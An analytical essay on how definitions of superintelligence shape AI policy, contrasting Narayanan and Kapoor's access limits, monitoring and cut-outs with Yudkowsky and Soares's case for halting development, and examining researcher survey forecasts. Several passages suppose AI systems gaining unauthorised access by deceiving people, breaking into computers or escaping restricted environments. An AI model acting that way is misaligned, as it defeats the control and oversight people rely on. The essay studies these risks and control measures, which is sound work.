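*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a dangerous agent as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and argues that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Much of the policy disagreement is over which one to remove. The paper concentrates on building systems without goals of their own and limiting their means of acting.

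In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, the ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people should worry about power. They argue that people today owe their power to technology and not to better brains, a point Grace also makes by comparing Alice and Bob. To limit a system's power, they recommend measures familiar from other dangerous technologies, such as giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing cut-outs that stop it when something goes wrong. They oppose policies that try to keep AI in a few hands, partly because these would concentrate power.

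Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, want governments to agree internationally to stop the development of more capable systems. They reason that a machine that can steer well enough will get access nobody gave it, by deceiving people, breaking into computers or earning money, so limits on access will fail when they matter most.

Each side's definition makes its policy look natural. If superintelligence means being able to get one's way against all rivals, no restriction could hold it, and the only safe course is never to build it. If capability is separate from power, people can build capable machines and limit how much power they have. But the two sides also disagree about whether the next generation of machines will stay within limits on their access, which is a factual question that neither definition can settle. Narayanan and Kapoor predict,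 for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test that, and they can also check whether more capable systems break out of restricted environments more often than less capable ones.

Limits on access can also fail because companies and armies compete. Whoever gives their machines more authority may gain an advantage, so people might hand over the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to withhold. Their policy requires rules that bind competitors. A ban on development needs such rules on a larger scale because, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, AI development is a race that no single player can stop. They suggest that people who hope for a ban be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one, that those who rely on alignment look for ways to cooperate with AI systems, and that those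 who rely on oversight work on monitoring and preventing accidents.

Some critics think loose definitions have already distorted policy. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable number tied the loss of control to consciousness, autonomy or moral feeling. One defined an intelligent machine as a sentient one. Bareis and colleagues argue that such speculation distracts from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies, and they want regulators to look at how AI is built into society. Their criticism of the definitions is sound, because a law that applied only once machines became conscious would depend on something nobody knows how to test. But bad definitions don't show that the risk is small, since the arguments from supercapability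 and extreme power don't depend on consciousness.

Definitions also affect how much time governments think they have. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

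The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of more obstacles. Both forecasts were also unstable, as the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. The researchers answered before machines had proved any famous conjectures, so they might well give earlier dates today, but that is no reason to think the wording no longer matters.

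Writers who quote only one of the dates don't show readers how much it depends on the question's wording. Bales and colleagues, for instance, give 2047 as the date for superhuman general-purpose AI and leave out 2116. A minister may see a problem for people now at school after reading 2047, but leave it to their grandchildren after reading 2116. Neither question is about power, so someone could know both dates and still not know whether machines could take control.
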